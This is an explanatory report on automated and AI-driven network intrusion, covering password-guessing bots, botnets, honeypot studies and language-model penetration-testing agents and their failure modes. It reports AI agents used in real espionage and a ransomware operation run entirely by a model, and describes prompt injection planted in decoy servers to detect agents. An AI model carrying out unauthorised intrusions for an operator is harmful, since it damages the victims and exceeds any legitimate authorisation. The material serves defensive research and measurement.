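# Automated and AI-driven network intrusion: how far the tools have come

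## What counts as an automated intrusion?

An intrusion means gaining access to a computer system or network without permission, along with whatever the intruder does once inside. It is automated to the extent that software takes steps a person would otherwise have to take. As early as November 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next, reached several thousand computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Programs that guess passwords have long been routine. In newer tools, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decides what to try next. Security specialists began experimenting with such tools soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and criminals and states have since started using them.

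Much of the concern about automated intrusion comes from the shortage of skilled intruders, each of whom can work on only so many networks at once. Full automation would remove that limit and let attackers operate at a much greater scale, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts. But people use "automated" loosely, both for a program that tries ten passwords and stops and for software that empties a company's database overnight.

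### The stages of an intrusion

Take a furniture wholesaler with eighty employees. Shops place orders through its website. The office staff have laptops and a shared mail system, a file server holds contracts and price lists, and a database holds the accounts and the customer records.

An intruder usually starts by gathering information about the target, which specialists call reconnaissance. Much of this requires no access to the target's systems. The wholesaler's website names its sales staff, and anyone on the internet can check which of its systems respond to outside connections. Some intruders instead pick a weakness first and then look for anyone who has it.

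The intruder next has to get into the network. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists two typical routes: deceptive emails aimed at particular people, and weaknesses in public-facing web servers. A salesman might type his password into a fake login page, or the ordering site might run software with an unfixed flaw. Either way, the intruder now has a foothold, the first access inside the network. A foothold can be easy to lose. For example, it may disappear if the salesman changes his password the next morning.

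The salesman's account gives access to his mail and the price lists, but not the payroll. So the intruder tries to gain more privileges, perhaps through a carelessly set up administrator's account, and to move from the laptop to the file server and on to the database. An intruder who has other employees' real passwords can do this with the network's ordinary tools, which makes the movement harder to notice. The intruder then carries out the goal of the intrusion, such as copying the customer records or encrypting the company's files and demanding a ransom to unlock them.

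ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, divides all this more finely. The October 2026 edition lists fifteen attacker goals for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). (There were fourteen until April, when MITRE split evading defences into two goals, hiding from them and impairing them.) Several of these goals have no fixed place in the order, because an intruder looks around, stays hidden and tries to keep access throughout the intrusion.

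A tool may automate one stage and be no help with the others. A password-guessing bot, for example, gains access, which its owner may then sell to somebody else. Completing every stage is harder than the success rate on any one of them suggests. If a tool succeeded at each of the five stages above 80% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete the whole intrusion only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A tool that detects its failures and tries another method does better.

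### Vulnerabilities, exploits and permission

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions. Most are broad, covering poor procedures and internal controls as well as faulty machines. A help desk that resets the password of anyone who phones would qualify. Research on hacking tools mostly deals with a narrower kind, flaws in software or in how it is set up.

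An exploit is code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate achievements, and some vulnerabilities never get a working exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. (NIST's *zero day attack* entry is stricter and covers only previously unknown vulnerabilities.) Zero-days are valuable because companies have no fix to install. But an intruder can often do without one, because companies are slow to install the fixes that do exist.

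The wholesaler could also pay someone to break in. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to get into a system to find its weaknesses, and the UK government's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon* adds that the aim is to fix them. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes testers launching real attacks on real systems with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". Like criminals, they also look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. The difference is the owner's consent, which is given in a contract and may not be apparent from the technical steps.

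So attackers and security testers can use the same tools. According to MITRE, the group behind a September 2025 espionage campaign obtained open-source penetration-testing software. Governments have had difficulty controlling such software. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how a 2013 amendment added intrusion software to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports. Researchers and large vendors objected that the rule hindered routine defensive work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and negotiators later narrowed it.

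### What a language model agent is

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that can interpret and write both ordinary language and computer code. On its own, it only returns a response to a prompt and cannot act on a network. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on what they return. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, describes four steps in the loop: the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to decide what to do next. Inside the wholesaler's network, an agent might try the file server, find that the salesman's account has no rights there, and search his mail to find out whose account does.

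The model produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into actions and feed the results back. This software, called the scaffold, also gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the part that runs this loop the harness, but many writers use one word for both. An agent can attempt only what its tools allow, so two teams that test the same model with different scaffolds may reach different conclusions about it.

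Loops are common in software. Chess engines have one, and so in a sense did the Morris worm, which looked for the next machine and acted on what it found. But the worm's author had settled every possible step beforehand, whereas a language model works out its next step as it runs and may choose differently on a second run. This fixed set of steps is one of three limits on conventional tools that, according to Happe and colleagues, agents loosen. The other two are that the configuration bounds the damage and that only people with some training can use the tool. Each limit had been loosened before. Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, let many more people carry out attacks, but its contents were a fixed set and the operator picked the target. Happe and colleagues regard agents as new because they loosen all three limits at the same time, so that none can make up for the others.

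### Four degrees of automation

There is no agreed scale for how automated a hacking tool is. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) defines six levels, adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses four, numbered 0 to 3. To interpret the evidence on intrusions, it is enough to distinguish between a fixed program, an AI assistant that advises a person, a supervised agent and an unattended agent.

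A fixed program carries out steps that its author wrote in advance. It might try the same stolen passwords on login pages at millions of internet addresses, as botnets (groups of hijacked devices under common control) do. Nobody has chosen the wholesaler as a target. The program gets in if the salesman has reused one of those passwords, and it fails and moves on if the login page has an unusual layout. It can run without anyone present, but Mayoral-Vilches would call it automated rather than autonomous because it does not adapt to anything its author failed to foresee.

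With an AI assistant, a person runs the attack and asks the model for advice. The attacker describes what is visible from outside the network, and the model suggests which system looks weakest or drafts a convincing email to a salesman at the target company. The attacker then decides whether to follow the advice and carries out each step by hand. This may make a mediocre attacker faster or better, but the attacker still has to be present throughout and work on one network at a time.

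A supervised agent carries out the steps itself while a person sets the targets or approves key decisions. For example, the attacker names the wholesaler. The agent maps its systems, gets in, collects passwords and lists what it can reach, and the attacker picks the customer database. The September 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations worked roughly this way. According to MITRE, the operators had the agent summarise what it had collected and approved the summary before any data left the victim's network. Anthropic, the AI developer whose model they used, estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the effort was automated.

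An unattended agent goes from target to result without a person acting in between. The attacker gives it the wholesaler's name and an objective in the evening, and in the morning finds either a ransom note on the company's file server or a log of failed attempts. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* included no reported case of a general-purpose AI system conducting a whole real-world attack. That changed in July with JadePuffer, which Happe and colleagues describe as the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model.

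The line between supervised and unattended operation can be hard to draw. In 2025 XBOW, a commercial penetration-testing system, reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Its maker advertised it as fully autonomous, needing no human input. Yet the company's staff reviewed its roughly 1,060 findings before submitting them, as the platform's policy on automated tools required. By Mayoral-Vilches's standard, that review means XBOW was not fully autonomous, because a person who can veto something at any point is part of the system. This standard seems right for a customer deciding whether it still needs a security team. It is less clearly right for judging a threat, since a criminal has no platform policy to satisfy and can tolerate a few false alarms. Mayoral-Vilches's top level also requires a system to handle every security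 task in all conditions, including repairs, which is much more than an intruder needs.

A human approval step lets a well-meaning operator catch an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the victim from a malicious operator, who, as Happe and colleagues point out, can simply approve the attack.

A highly automated agent isn't necessarily skilled, since researchers can leave any agent to run unattended. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as how far an agent acts independently of its user, and capability as how well it performs on tests. Of the 47 offensive research systems in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, 39 were at the most autonomous level in 2025. Many such agents worked in sealed-off test environments, and they commonly failed because they made planning errors or lost context.

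### What a tool can do, what it adds, and what attackers have done

Reports about AI and hacking often fail to distinguish three questions: what a tool can do in a test, how much it adds to what a person could do without it, and what attackers have actually done with it.

The simplest tests of automated intrusion are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles in which the player has to recover a hidden string. More elaborate tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks. Because a computer can run and mark these tests, testers can cover many tasks and repeat each one under the same conditions. But automated tests are poor at modelling the back-and-forth of real misuse, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Experts who probe a model by hand can follow up on what they find,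 though their tests are harder to repeat. Puzzles are also built to have a solution, whereas a real company's network may have no way in and may have people watching it.

The second question is how much better people do with AI than comparable people do without it, which is called uplift. The natural way to measure it is a randomised trial. Researchers could build a copy of the wholesaler's network, randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both groups the internet but only one the AI, and compare how far each gets. The result depends heavily on what the group without AI is allowed to use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage over documents, search engines and ordinary software that are already available, so a model that breaks into a server might add almost nothing if a free program does the same. Conversely, a model that fails every test on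 its own could still be very useful to someone who knows when to ignore it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presupposes that AI helps. Good trials are scarce. The review in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, that had too few participants or no proper control group.

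For the third question there are only records of real attacks, from victims, investigators and the companies whose models the attackers used. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of misuse of Anthropic's models by the goals and techniques in ATT&CK. The 832 cases are, according to Anthropic, a subset of the accounts it banned, chosen because there was enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. Records like these are the only direct evidence of what attackers do, and they have large gaps. A developer can record only the misuse it detects, and it has no record at all when someone runs an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on a private computer. The victim's investigators may recover every command the intruder gave and still be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Failed attacks also mostly go unrecorded. If an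 agent tried the wholesaler and ninety-nine other firms and got into three, the incident reports would describe only the three successes.

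## What do password-guessing bots and botnets already do without AI?

Any server that accepts logins over the internet receives a steady stream of password guesses from software that uses no AI. This software costs almost nothing to run, and similar programs have been breaking into computers for decades. An AI agent is useful to an attacker only if it gets further than these programs, or gets as far with less human work.

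### Guessing, spraying and stuffing

A brute-force attack tries many passwords until one works. It is hopeless against a good password. Upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits make 62 symbols, so a random eight-character password is one of 62⁸ possibilities, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴. At 100 guesses a second, a rate few login pages would allow, a bot would need about 35,000 years to try half of them (1.1 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 100 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² seconds).

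Guessing is much faster if the attacker has already stolen a website's password file, which normally holds the passwords in scrambled form. The attacker can then test guesses on their own hardware, without a login page slowing them down. At ten billion guesses a second, which is realistic only for weakly scrambled passwords, trying half the possibilities takes about three hours. But this requires an earlier break-in, so it is mostly useful as a source of passwords to try elsewhere.

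Bots try likely passwords at a login page, including factory defaults and common choices such as "123456". In password spraying, a bot tries a few common passwords on many accounts, which avoids the lock that many systems put on an account after several wrong guesses. Suppose a furniture wholesaler has 80 employees, each with a 1% chance of having picked a particular common password. A bot that tries that password once on every account has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) of getting into at least one.

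Credential stuffing means trying username and password pairs stolen from one service on other services. It works because people reuse passwords. Verizon's *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing*, a supplement to the American telecoms company's yearly report on data breaches, examined passwords taken by infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. For the median user, only 49% of the passwords were distinct. (People with infected computers may be more careless than average.)

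### How a botnet spreads the work

A website can count wrong guesses from each internet address and block the addresses with the most. A botnet avoids this by spreading its guesses over many hijacked devices. If a site allows ten wrong logins per address per day, one computer gets ten guesses, while a botnet of a million devices gets ten million without any address standing out.

Attackers can pay to use a botnet that someone else built. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes, in November 2026. According to Google, the manufacturer had shipped the boxes with malware already installed, so nobody had to guess their passwords. The malware offered each owner's internet address to "residential proxy" services, whose customers pay to make their traffic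 look as if it comes from somebody's home. Krebs describes such services as a major source of account takeover activity, advertising fraud and the mass copying of websites. It is unclear how much of XCPE's own traffic was used to guess passwords.

A botnet's reported size depends on whether the source counts infected computers or internet addresses. At the end of August 2026, American and European authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003. It had no central server to seize, because the infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the operation cut off more than 15,000 infected computers. Ahmed (2026), in *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years*, gives a figure about 700 times as large because it counts internet addresses. Providers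 reassign addresses, so one infected computer can use many of them over time, and a running total also includes machines that their owners have since cleaned or thrown away.

### From attempts to stolen accounts

About 0.1% of credential stuffing attempts succeed, according to an estimate quoted by Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots. At that rate, a list of one million stolen username and password pairs would open about 1,000 accounts. A person typing by hand would give up long before the first success, but a bot loses almost nothing on the 999,000 failed attempts.

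That rate is a rule of thumb. The true rate must vary a lot with the age of the list and the site's defences, and good data are rare. *Detecting stuffing of a user's credentials at her own accounts* (2019), which proposed that websites cooperate to detect credential stuffing, found no datasets on how attackers carry it out.

Even a low success rate can do great damage. In 2023, attackers used credential stuffing to get into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe, 0.1% of the total. (Cloudflare's figure is a share of attempts, not accounts, so this doesn't confirm it.) From those accounts, the attackers used a feature that showed customers their genetic relatives to get information about roughly 6.9 million people.

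Akamai, which delivers web traffic for many big sites, estimated that it saw 30 billion credential-stuffing attempts in 2018. The number of stolen accounts was probably far below the 30 million that a 0.1% success rate would imply, because attackers try the same credentials repeatedly and defences block some attempts outright. *Detecting stuffing of a user's credentials at her own accounts*, which relays Akamai's estimate, warns that companies selling defences may exaggerate the problem.

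*How to end password reuse on the web* (2018) reports that 43% of the login attempts Akamai handled in November 2017, or 3.6 billion of 8.3 billion, involved credential abuse. Verizon more recently examined logs from single sign-on services, which let employees use one login for many work systems. On the median day, credential stuffing made up 19% of login attempts. The share was 25% at large companies and 12% at small ones. Akamai's figure covers mostly public websites and Verizon's covers workplaces, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline.

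Few of these attempts lead to a breach, so it helps to look at how confirmed breaches began. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 of them in 145 countries. Among breaches with a known way in, excluding staff errors and insider misuse, 13% began with credential abuse and 31% with the exploitation of a vulnerability. A year earlier, credential abuse was the most common way in, at 22%.

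Some of that fall comes from a change in how Verizon counts breaches. According to Descope, which sells login software, Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker tricks someone with an invented story. That category includes some cases that used to count as credential abuse. Under the old method, the figure would have been 16%. Credential abuse also appeared at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method, so attackers often use passwords after getting in some other way.

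None of these percentages counts bots separately. "Credential abuse" includes passwords that an intruder bought or stole with malware and then typed in by hand, so guessing and stuffing together probably started well under 16% of the breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws its cases from forensic firms, police forces, insurers and similar contributors, and a small shop that loses its mail account may never contact any of them. The cases date from November 2024 to October 2025, so they mostly predate the stronger agents of 2026.

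Verizon also found, according to Descope, that 73% of ransomware victims had a credential leak or infostealer infection within the year. This does not by itself show that leaked passwords lead to ransomware, because small organisations had a median of seven credential leaks a year and large ones about twenty, so many of the victims would have had a leak anyway.

### What decoy servers record

Honeypots, decoy systems set up to record attacks, give the most direct view of the bots. Many imitate a server that accepts logins over SSH, the standard way to control a server remotely. Bots also guess passwords for remote desktop, which does a similar job for Windows computers. Legitimate users have no reason to log in to a decoy, so nearly everything it records is an attack or a scan by someone surveying the internet.

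*Characterizing Large-Scale Adversarial Activities Through Large-Scale Honey-Nets* (Haikal, Hammad and Ismail, 2025) analysed 60.3 million events from a network of honeypots over 24 days. About 8.3 million were connections to web services and 4.6 million were connections to SSH, which is roughly 190,000 SSH connections a day. The paper calls the SSH connections brute-force attempts, but it infers this from their steady daily pattern. The honeypots are decoys that complete the opening exchange, record what arrives and disconnect. One of the busiest days was 6 January 2024, so the data are older than the publication date suggests. The paper reports nearly three times as much SSH guessing as an earlier paper, but the earlier paper studied datasets for intrusion detection, so the comparison is weak evidence of growth.

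A smaller study, *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025), recorded the logins themselves on a decoy cloud server, or honeypot. Of the 12,224 SSH connections it received in May 2025, 9,292 ended in a failed login, 2,008 in a successful one, and the other 924 in neither. The successes made up 18% of the logins, but this doesn't show how often attempts succeed on real servers, because whoever runs a honeypot decides which passwords it accepts. After the researchers removed sessions longer than 9.5 seconds as outliers, the median session lasted 3.6 seconds, too short for a person to type much. They thought that some of the long sessions might be people.

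*Salty Seagull* (2025) describes a decoy that imitated a ship's satellite communications equipment and ran from 3 April to 3 May 2025. It produced 175,290 log entries from 9,054 addresses, though one visit can produce many entries. Most login attempts went to Telnet, an old and unencrypted forerunner of SSH, where visitors tried generic usernames and passwords. The web dashboard, where an intruder interested in ships would have looked, recorded only one successful login. Nobody tried to change its passwords or install altered software. Most visitors apparently didn't notice or care that the equipment seemed to belong to a ship.

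Depending on the study, an "attempt" can be a connection, a login or a line in a log, and the studies ran different numbers of decoys. Their totals therefore can't be added up or compared to measure a trend. They do show that guessing is constant and mostly automatic, but not how many real servers the same bots entered.

### How far fixed programs went

Some fixed programs have done much more than guess passwords. The Morris worm of 1988 exploited flaws in mail and user-lookup software, and it also guessed passwords from account names and a built-in list of 432 words. Its author, Robert Morris, programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to install itself anyway one time in seven because administrators might fake the answer. That rate was far too high. Copies piled up until the machines slowed drastically, and the worm had no way to detect the mistake.

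In the 1990s, scanners such as SATAN and Nessus began to automate reconnaissance by checking networks for known weaknesses. Both administrators and intruders used them. In 2013, researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, which could check one type of service on nearly every public internet address in under 45 minutes from a single computer. Since then, a server with an obvious weakness has been very unlikely to go unnoticed, however obscure its owner.

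Finding unknown flaws is harder. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven automated systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair them and exploit them in their rivals' copies, with no human help. They combined known techniques, such as feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and working out mathematically which inputs lead to which parts of its code. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. The programs ran on a simplified operating system designed for the contest, with seven basic functions compared with hundreds in an ordinary one. Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

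Mirai, a much cruder program, had more effect that autumn. It spread among cameras, home routers and similar devices by trying about sixty factory-set username and password combinations over Telnet. At its peak, the botnet controlled some 600,000 devices. In October 2016 it flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach. A random password has 2.2 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, but Mirai needed only about sixty guesses because so many owners had never changed the factory password.

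In May 2017, the WannaCry worm carried out ransomware attacks from entry to ransom note without a human operator. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. So fully automated attacks are not new in themselves. WannaCry succeeded because so many machines had the same flaw and encrypting the files was worthwhile on all of them. It was also brittle. Each copy checked for a certain web address before running, and when a security researcher registered that address, new copies shut themselves down.

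Fixed programs can't adapt, so they do badly when the next step depends on the victim. A credential-stuffing bot that gets into a salesman's account at a wholesaler can record the password and move on. It can't read his mail to find out who runs the payroll or judge which documents are valuable, so people have usually done that work.

### What stops the bots

Simple defences, such as limiting the rate of guesses, stop much of this activity. At five guesses an hour, a bot gets 43,800 tries a year at an account, which is far too few to guess a random password but enough to work through a list of common ones. A limit on each account also works against a botnet, because switching addresses doesn't get around it, but spraying a few guesses across many accounts can stay under the limit.

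*SSHafe* (2026) describes a laboratory test of automatic blocking. On an unprotected server, a password-guessing program kept running and used much of the processing power. When the blocking system was on, it detected the attack and disabled password logins for the account, and the program quit. The test used one virtual machine and one guessing tool, so it shows that the idea works but reveals little about how the system would perform on a busy network. An attacker can also exploit the blocking to lock out the account's real owner deliberately.

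Neither measure does much against stuffing, where the first guess may be correct. One remedy is to check passwords against known leaks. *AdaptAuth* (2025) describes a system that compares a login with four billion stolen ones on a Google server without either side seeing the other's data. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) summarises a study of breach warnings in which only 26% of warned users changed their password. Companies can instead refuse leaked passwords, but many haven't done so. At the median organisation, about 4% of accounts used a password that appears in breach data, according to Descope's summary of Verizon's report. The success rate of stuffing should be much lower than that, because an attacker also needs the username that goes with the password.

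Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Attackers can still trick people into handing over the code or approving a login. Passkeys prevent most of these attacks. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key that stays under the user's control, while the website stores only a matching public key. The passkey won't work on a fake version of the site, and an account that accepts only passkeys has no password to guess or reuse, so guessing, spraying and stuffing all fail.

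Many accounts still accept weaker login methods. In an industry survey cited by Descope, 57% of organisations that had introduced passkeys still relied mainly on logins that a fake website can capture. Verizon found that only 23% of the outside suppliers in its data had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. None of these login defences would have stopped the 31% of breaches that began with a vulnerability.

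Websites are often poor at recognising bots. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). This may overstate the risk of password guessing, because a site that lets a bot load a page won't necessarily let it try a thousand passwords.

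### How much of the traffic comes from AI agents?

In late 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began looking for AI agents among the bots. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an SSH decoy on ten internet addresses in several countries. The researchers planted instructions in the text that the server displays, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions asked for the answer to a simple general-knowledge question, which a language model might give but a fixed program would ignore.

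A curious person might also follow the planted instructions, so the researchers measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Ordinary bots were just as fast, so the method needs both tests. One visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers thought it was probably a human.

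Over about three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight seemed to come from AI agents. Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers* puts the share at about one in a million. By December 2025 the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, only three of which had passed both tests. The 14 attempts came from seven addresses, two of them almost identical, so there may have been no more than six attackers.

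At the end of 2025, agents that this method could detect made up a negligible share of SSH password guessing. The busiest single address on the dashboard had made about 156,000 attempts, more than 11,000 times as many as all the suspected agents combined. The agents' share of the threat may be larger than their share of attempts. Bots make vast numbers of attempts because nearly all of them fail, while an agent that studies one company for an hour might make a few dozen and still be more dangerous. Palisade's decoy also covered only public SSH servers, where a simple bot already does well and an agent has little to add.

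The method has probably become less sensitive too. It catches only agents that obey the planted text, and Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models to resist such text. A model that reasons at length before each command would also be slow enough to pass for a human. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoy services that don't depend on fooling the model. For example, the agent has to write a short description of a change to the system before it can obtain what looks like a set of credentials. In tests, the wording of the description, together with any model name the agent gave, identified the right model out of 15 with about 90% accuracy. This helps a defender work out which model is attacking, but it doesn't measure how much internet traffic comes from agents.

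Figures from ordinary websites are harder still to interpret. Rijo reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months in DataDome's data. Some of these requests may come from assistants logging in for their owners, and others from bots that only pose as AI. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 414,210 credential-stuffing visits to one online marketplace went unnoticed because the bots posed as an AI agent. It also describes a real agent that posed as an ordinary desktop browser.

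Investigators of actual break-ins often can't tell whether AI was involved either. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) concludes that AI assistance is probably more common than any vendor can prove. Sophos sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the technical point is sound. If an agent launches an ordinary password-guessing program and waits for the results, the honeypot records only that program's activity.

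## How do language models run a penetration test, and where do they get stuck?

An agent that launches a password-guessing program still has to choose the program, read its output and decide what to do next. Most research on how agents make these decisions uses penetration tests on deliberately vulnerable practice machines.

### The working loop

Suppose the furniture wholesaler asks a tester whether an outsider could reach its customer database. The tester gives an agent this goal and the ordering site's address, and the agent starts its loop. It might first find out which software the site runs, then revise its plan based on the answer. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their agent typically called the model 12 times for a single web puzzle and 234 times for a small simulated company network.

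In most rounds, the agent must choose between exploring further and committing to a lead. A human tester surveys the target broadly, follows the most promising lead and drops it after enough failures. The agent has to make the same judgement without knowing whether a lead needs three more steps or thirty, or whether it will succeed.

Many scaffolds therefore make the model keep an explicit plan that records which leads are open, finished or abandoned. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 81 papers, reports that early systems stored this plan as a tree. Trees are poorly suited to tasks that run in parallel or lead back to an earlier point, so some later systems use graphs. For example, a password found on the salesman's laptop may reopen a lead the agent had abandoned.

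A model can lose findings that its plan depends on, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and network scans produce a lot of text. Accuracy also drops well before the window is full. In a controlled test by Deng and colleagues, it fell from 94% to 61% as earlier text came to fill 80% of the window. Scaffolds therefore summarise old results or store them in a separate database. But a summary may leave out a password the agent needs later, and a database helps only if the agent looks in it.

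Some systems divide the work among several agents, often the same model with different instructions. A planner might keep track of the whole test while an executor carries out one task and an evaluator checks the result, so that each has less text to process. But the agents then have to pass their findings to one another. Peng, Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 logs for *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) and found that this failed in many ways. In one system, three planners gave the executor conflicting advice. In another, the executor reported so little about its failures that the planner kept assigning nearly the same task.

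Agents also have trouble recovering from errors. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) examines two remedies: letting the agent revise its plan after a partial failure, and monitoring each step as it runs.

### From adviser to agent

PentestGPT, released in 2023, kept a task tree, proposed the next step and interpreted the output, but a person had to run every command and relay the result. On 13 practice machines, it completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 used directly.

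Researchers soon removed the need for a person to relay commands. HackingBuddyGPT, also from 2023, ran its own commands on a test machine to gain more privileges. By 2024, several systems gave a model direct access to scanners and exploits. These systems did well on short jobs, but on long ones the context window filled up with old output. Many systems from 2024 and 2025 therefore split the job among agents.

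Since 2025, some developers have trained the model itself by letting it attack practice targets and rewarding it when an attempt verifiably succeeds, for example when it recovers the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task. He et al. describe a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that was trained this way and gained higher privileges on Linux test machines 95.8% of the time. That was close to Claude Opus's result, at less than a hundredth of the running cost. But gaining privileges is only one stage of an intrusion. Training for longer attacks is harder because successes are rare and the target has to be reset after each attempt.

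This history is less orderly than the four phases that He and colleagues describe, in which each phase solved the main problem of the one before. In 2026, some of the simplest designs were among the better ones. Peng and colleagues ran 13 purpose-built systems and two general coding agents on the same 22 web challenges, all with the same open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2. The coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, are made for software developers, and the researchers gave them only a short prompt and general tools. They scored 72 and 69 out of a possible 130 points. Nine of the 13 purpose-built systems did worse, and the best scored 88. A modified version of PentestGPT came last with 18.

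### Why agents get stuck

Deng, who also led the original PentestGPT work, and his colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five systems. In 42% of them, the agent had a reasonable idea but failed because it lacked a tool or some knowledge, issued a faulty command, or misread the output. Ordinary engineering can fix much of this. Better tool documentation alone raised PentestGPT's success on a set of web challenges from 27% to 38%.

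In the other 58%, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but forgot something it had found (18% of all failures), committed too early to one lead (16%), misjudged the balance between exploring and attacking (12%) or failed to combine successful steps into a complete attack (12%).

Better tools helped more on short tasks. They resolved 68% of failures on web challenges of one to three steps, but on a simulated network that required five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted whatever tools the agent had.

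Deng and colleagues say the second group of failures all occur because agents can't estimate how difficult a lead is while they are working on it. On one practice machine, the old PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to crack stolen passwords and never tried another way past the login. Its successor, PentestGPT v2, keeps a running estimate of difficulty, and it solved the machine. It switched leads after about five steps on average, compared with twelve for the old version.

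Peng and colleagues attribute more of the failures to memory. In one system they studied, the model often wrote notes but read them only twice in all the logs, once to sum up at the end and once when the notes misled it. Another system had a note-taking function that its programmers never connected. A system that showed the model its important notes in every round did better, and completed an attack that required exploiting several weaknesses in sequence.

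More stored information can also make an agent perform worse. Removing the reference library of attack knowledge from six systems clearly improved three of them, one from 42 points to 57. The libraries had often returned material that didn't match the target and misled the agent.

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that worked freely, agents that wrote their own plan first, and agents that followed a plan written by an expert. Each agent started with a foothold in a test network and had to move through it to a protected file. Agents with expert plans completed more tasks, which suggests that planning matters. But agents failed often in all three conditions, mainly because of faulty commands, an unstable test environment and mishandled credentials.

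### Forgetting or failing to commit?

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested the memory explanation directly, using two versions of PentestGPT. The older version needs a person to run the commands, but in this experiment that person only did what the model proposed. It used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on university computers. The newer version, which used Claude Opus 4.8, is autonomous and stores its findings in a database outside the model.

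Both versions attacked three public practice machines. The Kimi system solved the easiest in all five attempts but stalled on the other two. It completed 7 of 14 subtasks in its only attempt at one, and 9 and 7 of 14 in its two attempts at the other. The Claude system solved every machine in all three attempts.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model, because the scaffold, memory and degree of autonomy also changed. Either model may also have seen public walkthroughs of the machines in training. The Kimi result is still notable because an open-weight model can run without a provider that might refuse. Kimi got about halfway through attacks that it couldn't finish.

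The researchers then gave both systems an extra record of what they had already examined. It didn't improve the outcomes, and in the older system it nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per round. This was a weak test of the memory explanation, because the Claude system was already solving everything and hadn't been repeating forgotten work, and the researchers tried the record in the Kimi system only on the machine it could already solve.

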